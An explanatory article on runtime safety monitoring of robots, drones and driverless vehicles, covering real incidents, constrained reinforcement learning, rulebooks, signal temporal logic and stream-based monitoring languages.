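# Runtime safety monitoring of autonomous systems, with safety criteria tracked separately from performance

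## What runtime safety monitoring is

Runtime safety monitoring means checking, while a machine operates, whether it still meets the conditions its safety depends on. These machines act in the physical world with little or no moment-to-moment human control, and include driverless cars, delivery robots, drones and larger aircraft, ships, and warehouse and factory robots. Engineers test them before release, but no test programme covers every condition they later meet. The result of a runtime check may trigger an immediate stop, contribute to a count across a whole fleet, or lead engineers to re-examine the argument they relied on to release the machine.

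Programs without a body, such as chatbots or trading software, fall outside the subject, although they also need monitoring. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act through hardware, explains the difference by the consequences of a wrong prediction, which may degrade information or a service in a digital system but may cause unsafe motion, unintended contact, damage or injury in a physical one. An operator can also suspend a program to inspect it, but a vehicle in motion keeps moving during the inspection.

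Runtime safety monitoring has roots in both software and aviation. Runtime verification, a branch of computer science, took its name from a workshop in 2001. Proving in advance that a large program is correct is often too hard, so researchers check individual runs of the program instead. At NASA's Ames Research Center, Klaus Havelund and Grigore Roșu proposed a tool that compared single runs of Java programs with rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. Typically, a rule might require a program to check that a list has another item before fetching it. Checking a run covers less than a proof does, but it applies to the real program rather than a model of it. In aviation, monitoring for faults takes place during flight. On some fly-by-wire airliners, a flight-control computer has one channel that computes commands and another that checks them. If the two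 disagree, a different computer takes over.

Software research also supplied the distinction between runtime verification, which detects violations after the fact, and runtime enforcement, which blocks or edits unsafe actions. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a paper on updating robot software, cites a survey by Könighofer and colleagues for this distinction. Enforcement is harder on a physical machine because a vehicle, for example, keeps moving while its braking command is delayed. Some software enforcers hold back a program's output until they can judge it, but *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) rejects such buffering and delaying for reactive systems, which have to respond to their surroundings continuously.

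### A delivery vehicle crosses a street

One example of an autonomous system is a knee-high delivery vehicle that carries groceries along the pavement at 6 km/h and crosses one road at a junction with pedestrian lights. Its sensors are cameras, wheel counters, a satellite receiver and perhaps a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances). Perception software, usually a neural network trained on example images, converts their readings into a description of the scene: a pedestrian four metres ahead, a kerb, a bus approaching from the left, a green light. Planning software picks a path and a speed. Control software turns that plan into motor and brake commands many times a second.

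A monitor can attach at any of these stages. A monitor at the sensors can check that the lidar still delivers scans. One between the camera and the perception software can compare the light levels and colours of each image with those in the test data. One after perception can look for contradictions, such as a pedestrian who disappears from one frame to the next. A monitor at the planning stage can compute whether the chosen path keeps enough distance from everyone nearby, and one after control can compare the commanded speed with the measured one. Other monitors can watch the whole machine, including its battery and its radio link to a remote operator.

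Where a monitor attaches to the system matters because it inherits upstream errors. At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, a delivery robot in Tallinn entered a pedestrian crossing against a red light. A city bus braked sharply and collided with it, and standing passengers fell. Up to nine people were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). The robot's operator, Starship Technologies, said the robot had misread the light, and blamed the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle signals, according to the incident register The Machine Record in *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. If that explanation is right, a monitor that took the colour of the light from the same perception software would have found nothing wrong. It would have had a better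 chance of detecting the danger if it had ignored the light and estimated whether any vehicle could reach the crossing before the robot cleared it.

### The basic terms

A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm unless something interrupts it. In Tallinn, the hazard was a robot in the path of a bus. The injured were bus passengers whom the robot never touched, so a rule that only forbade contact with people would not have covered this hazard.

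Such a rule is a safety criterion, a stated condition whose breach raises the risk of harm. Examples are "keep at least one metre from pedestrians" and "enter the road only if no vehicle will reach the crossing first". A performance measure records how well the system does its job, for instance deliveries completed, average speed or the state of the groceries on arrival. A robot that crosses on red without an accident may still do well on those measures.

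The controller is the component, often learned from data, that determines what the system does. In the delivery vehicle, the controller is mainly the planning software; the control stage only carries out the plan. A runtime monitor observes the system while it operates and checks whether a criterion holds.

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions its makers designed it for. DGITM (2022), the French transport ministry's directorate for infrastructure and transport, collects standard definitions, which include road types, speed range, weather, time of day and the presence or absence of certain traffic features. For the delivery vehicle, the domain might be the pavements of four districts, in daylight or under street lighting, without snow. The survey of embodied systems calls for more detailed boundaries for robots, since a label like "indoor operation" leaves out the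 payload, the tools and the distance to people.

When a monitor classifies the controller as unsafe, a simpler fallback behaviour, such as slowing down and pulling aside, takes over and tries to reach a minimal risk condition. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, part of the British standards body's vocabulary, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a vehicle cannot complete its trip because of a breakdown, a failure of the driving system or a departure from the operational design domain. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposal for UN guidance, calls this a "mitigation risk condition", in which the vehicle should be fully stopped with the parking brake on. Its examples range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot.

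Stopping immediately is not always safest. A delivery vehicle that halts halfway across a road stays in the path of traffic, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also lists robots that are balancing, supporting a person or holding a hazardous object. Even stopping in a sensible place can lead to a dispute. After a bus and a delivery robot collided in Tallinn, Starship said telemetry showed that its robot was at a safe spot beside the road for several minutes. Loštšin (2026), in *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, reported for the Estonian public broadcaster that the robot left the scene before the police arrived.

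Monitors can make errors. A missed hazard is a dangerous situation in which the monitor raises no alert. A false alarm is an alert or intervention when no hazard is present. For example, the delivery vehicle brakes for a plastic bag, which delays the groceries and blocks the pavement for a wheelchair user. A stricter threshold usually means fewer missed hazards and more false alarms. Monitors can also fail outright because their data is stale, their service is interrupted, or they send more alerts than their recipients can handle.

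### Why testing before release does not suffice

A test result holds for the tested version of the system under the test conditions. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that laboratory and simulation tests commonly restrict the objects, workspace, task length, communication link and behaviour of people nearby. A simulation is also only as accurate as its model of the world, and physical trials cover a limited number of scenarios and hours.

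The street may change after release if the council replaces the lamps, a shop puts a bright sign beside the crossing, or snow hides the kerb. The perception software then receives data that differ from those used in training and testing, a difference engineers call distribution shift. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, note that an assumption about the surroundings may be wrong from the start or become wrong after release. More careful testing could expose an assumption that was wrong from the start, but not a change that hasn't happened yet.

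The machine also changes when developers retrain the perception model, update firmware, swap a camera or fit a heavier cargo box, and evidence from the old configuration may no longer apply to the new one. According to the survey, an update that improves the average benchmark score may still be unsafe to release, because an average can hide rare failures. For example, a retrained model might recognise more pedestrians overall but fewer of those carrying umbrellas.

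Rare situations are difficult partly because a test programme may never encounter them. Coco, which runs delivery robots in several cities, called one incident the first of its kind in more than a million miles of deliveries, in a statement included in GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*. If a type of incident occurs once per million miles on average, at a constant rate, a test programme of 100,000 miles has about a 90% chance of never encountering it, and a programme of a million miles has a 37% chance. The mileage is the company's own figure and a single incident is weak evidence of the true rate, but the calculation applies to any event that rare.

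Other situations go unseen because they combine familiar things in an unfamiliar way. On 20 September 2026 a driverless Waymo car drove through a street market in Denver while vendors were setting up their stalls; nobody was injured. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo vehicle drove through the South Pearl Street Farmers Market* gives two versions. The organisers said the car drove around the barricades. A local broadcaster, KDVR, reported that the barricades stood to one side to let vendors through, and that the car followed a vendor's vehicle past a "Road Closed" sign. If the organisers are right, the car failed at something an ordinary test could have included, whereas to test for what KDVR reported, a designer would have had to imagine a closed road with an open barrier and another vehicle leading the way in.

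Standards bodies and regulators now also plan for the period after release. ISO's draft *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2024) covers activities after deployment as well as design and testing. The UN rules on automated driving adopted in June 2026 go further. According to the session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the group that drafted the rules said they rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but expects the "true test" to come from operational experience.

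### Three time scales

An autonomous system can become unsafe in less than a second or gradually over a season, so monitoring runs at several speeds. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy give the example of an autonomous road vehicle whose monitors span this whole range. The thresholds in the example illustrate a method and do not come from a vehicle in service.

The fastest checks run on board, within fractions of a second. One item in the example is a lidar that stops supplying data to the software that detects objects. In 0.3 seconds the delivery vehicle covers half a metre, while a car at 50 km/h covers about four metres, which leaves little time to consult a remote server or a person. Detection alone achieves nothing if it comes after the last moment for a safe response. For this reason *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* asks designers to specify, for each condition they monitor:

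- the assumption or constraint at stake (perception has a fresh lidar scan);
- the signal and how often the monitor reads it (the time of the last scan, ten times a second);
- the threshold (0.3 seconds without a new scan);
- the response and its deadline (start to slow down within a further 0.1 seconds);
- who confirms or resolves the event (a remote operator, before the vehicle sets off again).

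The entries in brackets are invented values for the delivery vehicle.

Statistics from a fleet of vehicles take weeks to collect. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy propose counting the pedestrians that the detection software misses per 1,000 miles, across all vehicles, and investigating when the rate is more than 10% above the rate found in testing. In their example, the tested performance was comfortably better than the safety requirement, so a 10% rise still meets the requirement but gives early warning that the vehicles are not performing as the tests predicted. The detector has no record of the people it failed to detect, so somebody has to find the misses afterwards, for instance by comparing its output with recordings or with data from another sensor.

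This check needs a fleet to collect enough miles. Suppose that tests found two misses per 1,000 miles, so the trigger is 2.2. Counts vary by chance, and the difference between those rates reaches two standard deviations only after about 200,000 miles. A single delivery vehicle that travels 20 miles a day would take 27 years to cover that distance, while a fleet of 500 would take 20 days.

Over months, engineers revise the safety argument itself, known as the safety case. It might assume that the cameras remain accurately calibrated, and in the worked example a camera that has gone more than six months without calibration counts as evidence against the argument. Reviewers must then trace every claim that depends on the camera and either record why the claim still stands or act, even though the lapse does not prove that the vehicle is dangerous. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy suggest limiting speed,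 banning operation in a particular environment or, in the extreme, grounding the fleet. They also want the argument reviewed at planned intervals even when no threshold has been crossed, because the monitors may need to change as monitoring technology improves or new legal requirements appear.

Operators sometimes need to restrict a system's use before the next scheduled review. Starship, for example, routed its robots away from the Tallinn junction while its investigation was still under way. Results from the fast checks also feed into the slow ones. A lidar dropout that ends in a clean stop is a success for the on-board monitor. But if such stops become more frequent across the fleet, the safety margin may be shrinking even though no single stop counts as a failure, and the claim that the lidar is reliable needs to be reviewed.

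## Scoring safety separately from performance

A fleet operator collects safety counts alongside figures for trips completed, speed and comfort, and the two sets of measures often conflict. A new software version may complete more trips but break a safety criterion more often, and somebody has to decide whether to release it. The same conflict arises in training, when developers define what counts as good behaviour, and in operation, when planning software picks a path.

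Engineers usually resolve conflicts between safety and performance in one of three ways. With a weighted sum, they subtract a penalty for each safety violation from the performance score. With a constraint, they set a limit on violations and choose the best-performing option within it. With a strict priority order, they compare the options on safety first and use performance only to break a tie.

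### One example under all three methods

Suppose a delivery company gives each version of its software this score:

Score = completion percentage − 0.5 × violations per 10,000 trips

Version A completes 95% of its trips with 2 violations per 10,000, and scores 94. Version B completes 98% with 6 violations per 10,000, and scores 95, so it ranks higher despite having three times the violation rate.

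This result comes from the weight of 0.5, which treats one violation as equal to half a percentage point of completion, or 50 trips in 10,000. B completes 300 more trips than A and has four more violations. That is 75 extra trips per extra violation, more than the 50 needed, so B scores higher. Any weight above 0.75 would reverse the result. Few people could say whether the right weight is 0.5 or 0.8, and the final scores of 94 and 95 don't show that the decision depends on it.

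A third version, C, shows how the methods differ. It is so cautious that it completes only 60% of its trips, and it has one violation per 10,000 trips.

| Version | Trips completed | Violations per 10,000 trips | Weighted score | Within a limit of 3? | Place in a strict priority order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 2 | 94 | yes | 2nd |
| B | 98% | 6 | 95 | no | 3rd |
| C | 60% | 1 | 59.5 | yes | 1st |

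The weighted sum selects B. The constraint rules B out and selects A, which completes more trips than C. The priority order selects C, and the company gives up more than a third of its completed trips to avoid one violation in 10,000.

A strict order also ranks systems on differences that may be due to chance. If A and B had each driven 10,000 trips and were equally safe, eight violations would still split at least this badly against B about one time in seven. A limit has a weakness too, since it treats 2.9 violations per 10,000 trips as acceptable and 3.1 as not. But a regulator or a resident can dispute a limit of three violations per 10,000 trips far more easily than a weight of 0.5.

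### Constraints in training

Many controllers learn by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and adjusts itself to collect as much reward as possible. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made an early and detailed case for keeping safety out of that reward. They pointed out that if the reward includes a penalty for unsafe behaviour, a designer can't calculate in advance how heavily to weight it to produce a required level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the system learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the system may learn nothing. A fixed weight also doesn't account for what happens during training, which matters if a real robot does the learning. They added that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which reducing unsafe behaviour further no longer makes the system usefully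 safer. A designer can set a limit at that point, but a weighted sum of performance and safety keeps rewarding reductions beyond it.

Their proposed framework was the constrained Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, a system observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, whose probabilities depend only on the current state and the action. The constrained version adds one or more costs, which the system records separately from the reward. A delivery robot might have one cost for each moment it spends within a metre of a pedestrian and another for each time it enters the road in front of a vehicle. The task is to find a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, that solves this problem:

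maximise R(π) subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for i = 1, …, k

Here R(π) is the expected total reward, Cᵢ(π) is the expected total of cost i, and dᵢ is the limit people have set for that total.

The usual solution gives each limit a Lagrange multiplier λᵢ, a penalty weight that the training procedure adjusts as it goes:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ₁(C₁(π) − d₁) − … − λₖ(Cₖ(π) − dₖ)

Training alternates between changing the policy to raise L at the current multipliers and adjusting each multiplier in proportion to the gap between its cost and the limit. A multiplier rises while the cost is over the limit and falls, though never below zero, while the cost is under it.

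In an example with versions A and B, the limit is 3 violations and the multiplier starts at 0.5. It rises by 0.1 for each violation above the limit and falls by 0.1 for each one below. At 0.5, B is ahead. B exceeds the limit by 3, so the multiplier rises to 0.8 and A moves ahead. A is under the limit by 1, so the multiplier falls to 0.7 and B moves ahead again. After that, the procedure repeats a cycle of three rounds with A and one with B. Real training gradually adjusts one neural network instead of switching between two finished versions, but this kind of oscillation is a well-known problem there too.

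A designer who separates costs from rewards can still choose the wrong costs. A rule against contact with people would have missed the injured bus passengers in Tallinn, and it would still miss them if it were written as a cost function. Ray and colleagues acknowledged the criticism that constraints merely move the problem of specifying good behaviour somewhere else. They answered that software can learn costs from human judgements, just as it can learn rewards. They also conjectured, but did not test, that a learned prohibition would transfer between tasks better than a learned goal, because a robot should not hit anyone whatever it is building.

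### A limit on an average permits individual breaches

In the cycle above, the four rounds average (6 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 3 violations per 10,000 trips, which is exactly the limit, even though one round ran at double the limit. A fleet with a quarter of its vehicles on version B would also meet the limit on average.

Experiments on Safety Gym, the benchmark that accompanied the 2019 paper, also limited only the average number of unsafe steps. Simulated robots move to targets, press buttons or push boxes among hazards in episodes of 1,000 steps, and the limit was an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. A robot with no unsafe steps in nine episodes and 250 in the tenth meets that limit. By default, each unsafe step also counts the same, whether the robot brushes against an object or rams it.

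Ray and colleagues list stricter kinds of limit from earlier research:

- A chance constraint caps the probability that the total cost of an episode exceeds a set amount.
- A tail-risk constraint caps the average cost of the worst outcomes, for instance the worst 5%.
- A per-state constraint caps the expected cost in every situation separately, so that good behaviour on empty pavements cannot offset bad behaviour at crossings.

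Per-state limits are the hardest to train with because each state needs its own multiplier. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods that use a second neural network to supply these multipliers, and reports that this network amplifies the oscillation. Even a per-state limit constrains an expectation that developers estimate during training, so a runtime monitor is still needed to check whether a robot is too close to a pedestrian at a given moment.

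### How constraints perform in experiments

In the 2019 experiments, adding a Lagrange multiplier to a standard learning method to enforce the constraints removed about 97% of the excess over the safety limit, but kept only 24% of the reward, averaged over 18 environments. In the environments with a four-legged robot, the constrained method's average reward was zero to the nearest thousandth.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of comparison with newer methods on eight simulated tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. It counted a method as safe on a task if the average cost per episode stayed below 25. The weighted-sum method, which subtracts the cost from the reward, was safe on 88% of the tasks at the easiest level, 38% at the middle level and 25% at the hardest. The method with a Lagrange multiplier was safe on 88%, 100% and 100%, but again earned little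 reward. A method called P3O, which raises its penalty when the system exceeds the limit, most often had the highest reward among the safe methods, in 8 of the 24 combinations of task and level, but it was safe in only 71% of the 24. So choosing a method still means trading safety against reward, even when every method has the same explicit limit.

Results from driving show more directly what a weighted sum can do to safety. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to further train a model that had learned to drive from recorded human trips. The table gives results on real scenes from the harder part of NAVSIM-v2, a driving benchmark.

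| Further training | Stayed on the drivable area | No at-fault collision | Progress score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9% | 95.3% | 0.836 |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 62.5% | 89.1% | 0.968 |
| Weighted sum, 80% of the weight on the drivable area | 64.3% | 88.7% | 0.967 |
| Constraints, each with a target of 99% | 92.8% | 95.7% | 0.796 |

With equal weights, the model made more progress and left the road more often. Putting a much larger weight on staying on the road hardly helped. Girgis and colleagues trace this to the training method, which rescales the scores of a group of sampled drives before the model learns from them. If the component scores are summed before rescaling, the components that vary most gain influence, whatever weights the designer chose. Rescaling each component before summing raised the figure to 76.5% with the same weights, still below the starting point.

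Constraints did much better and only slightly reduced progress, but they fell short of the 99% target, so a constraint should not be read as a guarantee. Girgis and colleagues also tried a reward that fell to zero after any serious violation. That model stayed on the drivable area in 80% of scenes, and they suggest that an all-or-nothing reward gives the software too little to learn from.

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the same remedy, a multiplier with reward and cost rescaled separately, to robot models that turn images and instructions into movements. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, extend the argument to all deep learning with non-negotiable requirements. Finding an acceptable weight takes trial and error, and each trial is a full training run. They also warn that a requirement expressed as a penalty can be "quietly relaxed".

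The best recent results suggest that safety need not always reduce reward. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaced the standard formula for the multiplier, whose exact solution jumps between extremes, with one that responds smoothly. On HASARD, a set of tasks in a first-person video game, the method met the limit on average cost in all six settings. In several, it earned more reward than the human baseline at a lower cost. These are averages in a game, so they don't show how often a single episode went badly.

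### Rulebooks

Priority orders are most useful when a vehicle cannot satisfy all its rules at once. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) presents a formal version developed for the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, then owned by the supplier Aptiv. Each rule assigns a number to every possible course of events, with zero for full compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. A rulebook is a ranked set of these rules. One course of events is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more severely, there is a higher-ranked rule that it breaks less severely.

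In the simplest example, a car comes upon an obstacle too late to stop. It can hit the obstacle or cross a double solid line into a free lane. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, so the car crosses the line.

Because each rule measures the degree of violation, a rulebook still gives guidance when every option is bad. For example, a rule that counts the time spent above 45 km/h still favors slowing down after the car has exceeded that speed, while a rule that only records whether the car exceeded it does not. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car still brakes when it cannot avoid an impact.

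The ranking can be incomplete. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as two rules that a designer might leave unranked relative to each other. Rules can also share a rank, and designers may then combine them in a weighted sum. A weighted sum is therefore a rulebook with a single rank, and a strict priority order is one with a separate rank for every rule. A rulebook can also imitate a constraint. If the top rule counts only violations above 3 per 10,000 trips, versions A and C both score zero on it, and A wins on completion. This keeps safety as the top priority while avoiding the extreme caution of version C.

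The ranking of rules can determine which vehicle a car hits when a collision is unavoidable. In one planning experiment, two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead of the car, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane, leaving no way to avoid a collision. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and so hit at a lower speed. When collisions for which the car was at fault ranked above those that others caused, it stayed in its lane, even though the impact was harder. Censi and colleagues argue that engineers should not set such priorities alone, and that regulation should set those on safety and liability after public debate. Their illustrative ranking puts human safety at the top and comfort and progress at the bottom. Their production system had about 15 rules, and they estimated that covering all the traffic rules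 of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200.

A strict order is slow to compute on a moving vehicle because the planner has to solve one optimisation problem for each rank, in sequence. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) approximates the order with a weighted sum that a planner can solve ten times a second. The weights for safety, traffic rules, comfort and efficiency are 100,000,000, 100,000, 100 and 1. These weights do not guarantee the ranking. The planner multiplies each weight by the square of the violation, so, ignoring units, a safety violation of 0.001 adds the same penalty as a comfort violation of 1.

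Spacing the weights apart still helped. In 150 simulated scenes built from real traffic, the planner's average compliance with sixteen safety and traffic rules was 0.04 percentage points below that of the recorded human drivers. With four equal weights the gap grew to 0.91 points, and with four equal but very large weights to 1.03. The simulator gave the planner perfect knowledge of its surroundings, which no real vehicle has.

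### Whether safety and performance can be separated

There are good reasons to doubt that safety and performance can be told apart, as separate scoring assumes. An over-cautious vehicle creates hazards, for example when it brakes for a shadow and the car behind hits it. A vehicle that is safe but useless never enters service, so it prevents no accidents. In Safety Gym, the four-legged robot that earned no reward came close to meeting its safety limit, and a planner that never moves would appear even safer.

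The boundary between safety and performance is also uncertain in practice. Hajieghrary and colleagues put following distance in the efficiency group of their planner but count it among the safety and traffic rules in their evaluation. In the work of Girgis and colleagues, the constraints are meant to limit the pursuit of the main objective, but that objective includes the time to a possible collision as well as progress and comfort. Rankings also depend on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, notes that for an ambulance on duty, progress may outrank rules of the road such as driving with the flow of traffic. The terms overlap as well. Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, define performance as how well a system operates, which includes how well it detects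 pedestrians, and reserve the term "safety performance indicator" for measures tied to a safety argument.

These points are good reasons not to treat safety and performance as independent, but keeping separate records does not require treating them that way. Separate records make the trade between them visible. A manager who sees only combined scores of 94 and 95 can release version B without noticing the trade. If the records instead show 95% with 2 violations and 98% with 6, the manager has to accept four more violations per 10,000 trips in exchange for 300 more deliveries, and can be asked to justify that decision.

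Separate records can also cover hazards caused by caution. If needless braking leads to rear-end collisions, the operator can count near misses from behind as a safety criterion instead of rewarding speed in general. A minimum performance requirement rules out a vehicle that is safe but useless. Hajieghrary and colleagues propose a separate measure of progress along the route. Their planner scores 0.91 on it, the human drivers score 0.93, and a planner that does nothing scores close to zero.

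Their evaluation also shows how a combined score can mislead. Two of its 25 rules measured how closely the planner followed the recorded human driver's path, which is a poor measure of safety when another lane would have done just as well. The planner did worse than the human in 44 scenes and better in 32 when scored on all 25 rules, but worse in 30 and better in 34 when scored on only the 16 safety and traffic rules.

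A single safety score can also hide trade-offs between criteria. The planner's average on those sixteen rules almost equals that of the human drivers, but it scores 2.9 percentage points lower on staying off surfaces where it should not drive and 2.3 points lower on keeping to the speed limit. Gains on other rules, such as 2.6 points in following distance, offset these drops. An operator therefore needs a record for each criterion. The planner keeps one by logging at every cycle which rules it relaxed and by how much. It cut into the three-metre buffer around other road users in 2.5% of steps and left its route corridor in about 17%.

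Such a log shows what the planner gave up, but not whether the trade-off was acceptable. Someone has to set limits for that, preferably before seeing the results, because afterwards it is tempting to choose limits that the favoured version passes.

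## Writing a safety criterion that can be checked during operation

A monitor can check a limit of three violations per 10,000 trips only if it can detect each violation. Engineers therefore translate each hazard into a condition on measurable quantities, then into a formula that the monitor can evaluate many times a second.

### From a hazard to a measurable condition

Suppose a small driverless shuttle travels at 18 km/h (5 m/s) and must follow the rule "do not hit a pedestrian". A contact sensor in the bumper could check that rule, but its first alert would come with the collision. A useful criterion is one that the shuttle would violate earlier, while it can still stop.

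The criterion can be based on the shuttle's stopping distance. Suppose the shuttle is travelling at 5 m/s, takes 0.5 seconds to react, and then slows by 5 m/s every second. It travels 2.5 m before the brakes act and another 5² / (2 × 5) = 2.5 m while braking. With a margin of one metre, the criterion becomes "the gap to the nearest pedestrian ahead is always at least 6 m".

"Ahead" has to mean a corridor not much wider than the shuttle, or the shuttle would break the rule whenever it passed someone on the pavement. The sampling rate matters because at ten readings a second the shuttle moves half a metre between readings. The calculation assumes that the pedestrian stands still. Someone who walks towards the shuttle at 1.5 m/s covers another 2.25 m in the 1.5 seconds the shuttle takes to stop, which is more than the spare metre. The designer has to enlarge the gap or record the assumption.

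### Signal temporal logic

A signal is a quantity that changes over time, such as the gap or the speed. Most criteria about signals need only two special words. "Always" means a condition holds at every moment of some period, and "eventually" means it holds at at least one moment of the period. A time window sets the period, as in "eventually, within 1 second".

Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced a formal language for such statements, now known as signal temporal logic. In this language, the shuttle's criterion for the next 60 seconds is:

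always[0, 60] (gap ≥ 6)

Without the brackets, "always" covers the whole period of operation. Many publications write □ or G for "always" and ◇ or F for "eventually".

One operator can sit inside another. In an example from a later paper by Maler and Ničković, a signal has to fall below 1 within 600 time units of a trigger and then stay there for at least 300. That is an "always" inside an "eventually". Rules of the form "if this happens, that must follow" use an arrow. Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, in *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, give a flight rule for NASA's experimental SwiftUAS aircraft, which must climb to 600 feet within 40 seconds of a take-off command:

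always (command = takeoff → eventually[0, 40] (altitude ≥ 600))

### The safety margin

A monitor can report more than whether a criterion holds. The safety margin, which the literature calls robustness, is a signed number that gives the distance from a violation. For the condition gap ≥ 6 at a single moment, the margin is gap − 6. For "always gap at least 6 m", it is the smallest value of gap − 6 over the period:

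margin = min over t of (gap(t) − 6)

If the minimum allowed distance is 6 m and four successive readings are 12, 9, 6.5 and 7 m, the readings exceed the minimum by 6, 3, 0.5 and 1 m. The margin is the smallest of these differences, 0.5 m. A fifth reading of 5.5 m would reduce the margin to −0.5 m, which is a violation.

The other operators follow the same pattern. "Eventually" takes the largest margin over the period instead of the smallest, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. For "eventually gap at least 10 m", the same four readings give margins of 2, −1, −3.5 and −3 m, so the overall margin is 2 m.

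Engineers also use the margin before release. Schirmer and colleagues describe work at Toyota in which a program searches for violations by changing the conditions of a simulation from run to run, for instance by raising a car's cruising speed, and pursuing changes that reduce the margin. A true-or-false result would not show which changes bring the system closer to a violation.

When a criterion mixes units, the size of the combined margin depends on an arbitrary choice of units, though its sign does not. Suppose the shuttle must also stay at or below 5 m/s and is travelling at 4.8 m/s. The margins are 0.5 m for the gap and 0.2 m/s for the speed, so the combined margin is the smaller of the two, 0.2. If speed is measured in km/h, its margin is 0.72 and the combined margin becomes 0.5. Designers can rescale each quantity first, but then they again have to choose weights. A minimum also ignores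 duration, so a gap of 6.5 m produces the same margin whether it lasts an instant or a minute.

### Why a monitor needs a third verdict

The shuttle's second rule is "if an obstacle is within 20 m, brake within 1 second":

always (distance ≤ 20 → eventually[0, 1] braking)

"Braking" needs a definition too. A brake command doesn't show that the shuttle actually slowed down, so the designer might require a measured deceleration of at least 2 m/s². The definition should also count a stationary shuttle as braking. Otherwise a shuttle that had correctly stopped in front of an obstacle would violate the rule a second later.

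Suppose an obstacle comes within 20 m at 10.2 seconds, and the shuttle has until 11.2 seconds to respond.

| Time | Distance | Braking? | Has the shuttle responded in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 s | 21 m | no | no response needed |
| 10.2 s | 20 m | no | not yet known |
| 10.8 s | 17 m | no | not yet known |
| 11.0 s | 16 m | yes | yes |

At 10.8 seconds, the shuttle still has 0.4 seconds left to brake, so a monitor with only two verdicts would be wrong to report either a violation or success. If the shuttle had not braked by 11.2 seconds, the verdict would have changed to "no".

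Bollig's lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) define the three verdicts. A monitor reports "true" if every possible continuation of what it has observed satisfies the rule, "false" if every continuation violates it, and "?" otherwise. Verdicts of "true" and "false" are therefore permanent. A monitor can never report "true" for the shuttle's complete rule while the shuttle is in service, because another obstacle may always appear. The verdict stays at "?" unless a violation makes it "false".

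Some rules, such as "the robot always eventually returns to its charger", can never be confirmed or found violated during operation, because any finite record could continue in a way that satisfies the rule or in a way that breaks it. If the rule instead sets a deadline, such as a return at least every eight hours, a monitor can detect a violation once eight hours have passed without a return.

An operator learns little from a "?" verdict on a shuttle that has behaved well all day. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes a set of verdicts that splits "?" into "presumably true", for a safety rule that nothing has yet violated, and "presumably false", for a required event that has not yet happened. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds verdicts for monitors that cannot observe everything relevant to the rule.

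### Stream-based languages for aircraft

Temporal logic is compact, but many checks on a real machine also need arithmetic, such as averages, counts or distances between moving objects. Stream-based monitoring languages combine the two. Input streams carry sensor readings, output streams compute new values from them, and triggers raise an alert when a condition becomes true. In RTLola, a language that researchers in Saarbrücken developed, a version of the shuttle's gap rule takes three lines:

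```
input gap: Float
output closing := gap < gap.offset(by: -1).defaults(to: gap)
trigger closing && gap < 6.0 "Too close to a pedestrian"
```

The second line compares each gap with the previous one, so the trigger does not fire for a pedestrian who is close but moving away. This makes the rule slightly weaker than "always gap at least 6 m". Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025) develop the same idea in *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* for a drone in shared airspace. Their monitor should alert the drone when another aircraft is near and has been approaching for five seconds. It should also detect when position reports stop arriving, which a rule about distance alone would miss.

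Because the language restricts what an engineer can write, software can analyse a specification before flight. For the shuttle's rule, it can show that the monitor needs to store only one earlier gap. An average over a time window also needs a fixed amount of memory, but a median requires the monitor to keep every reading in the window. Schirmer and colleagues therefore advise against using measures like the median in flight.

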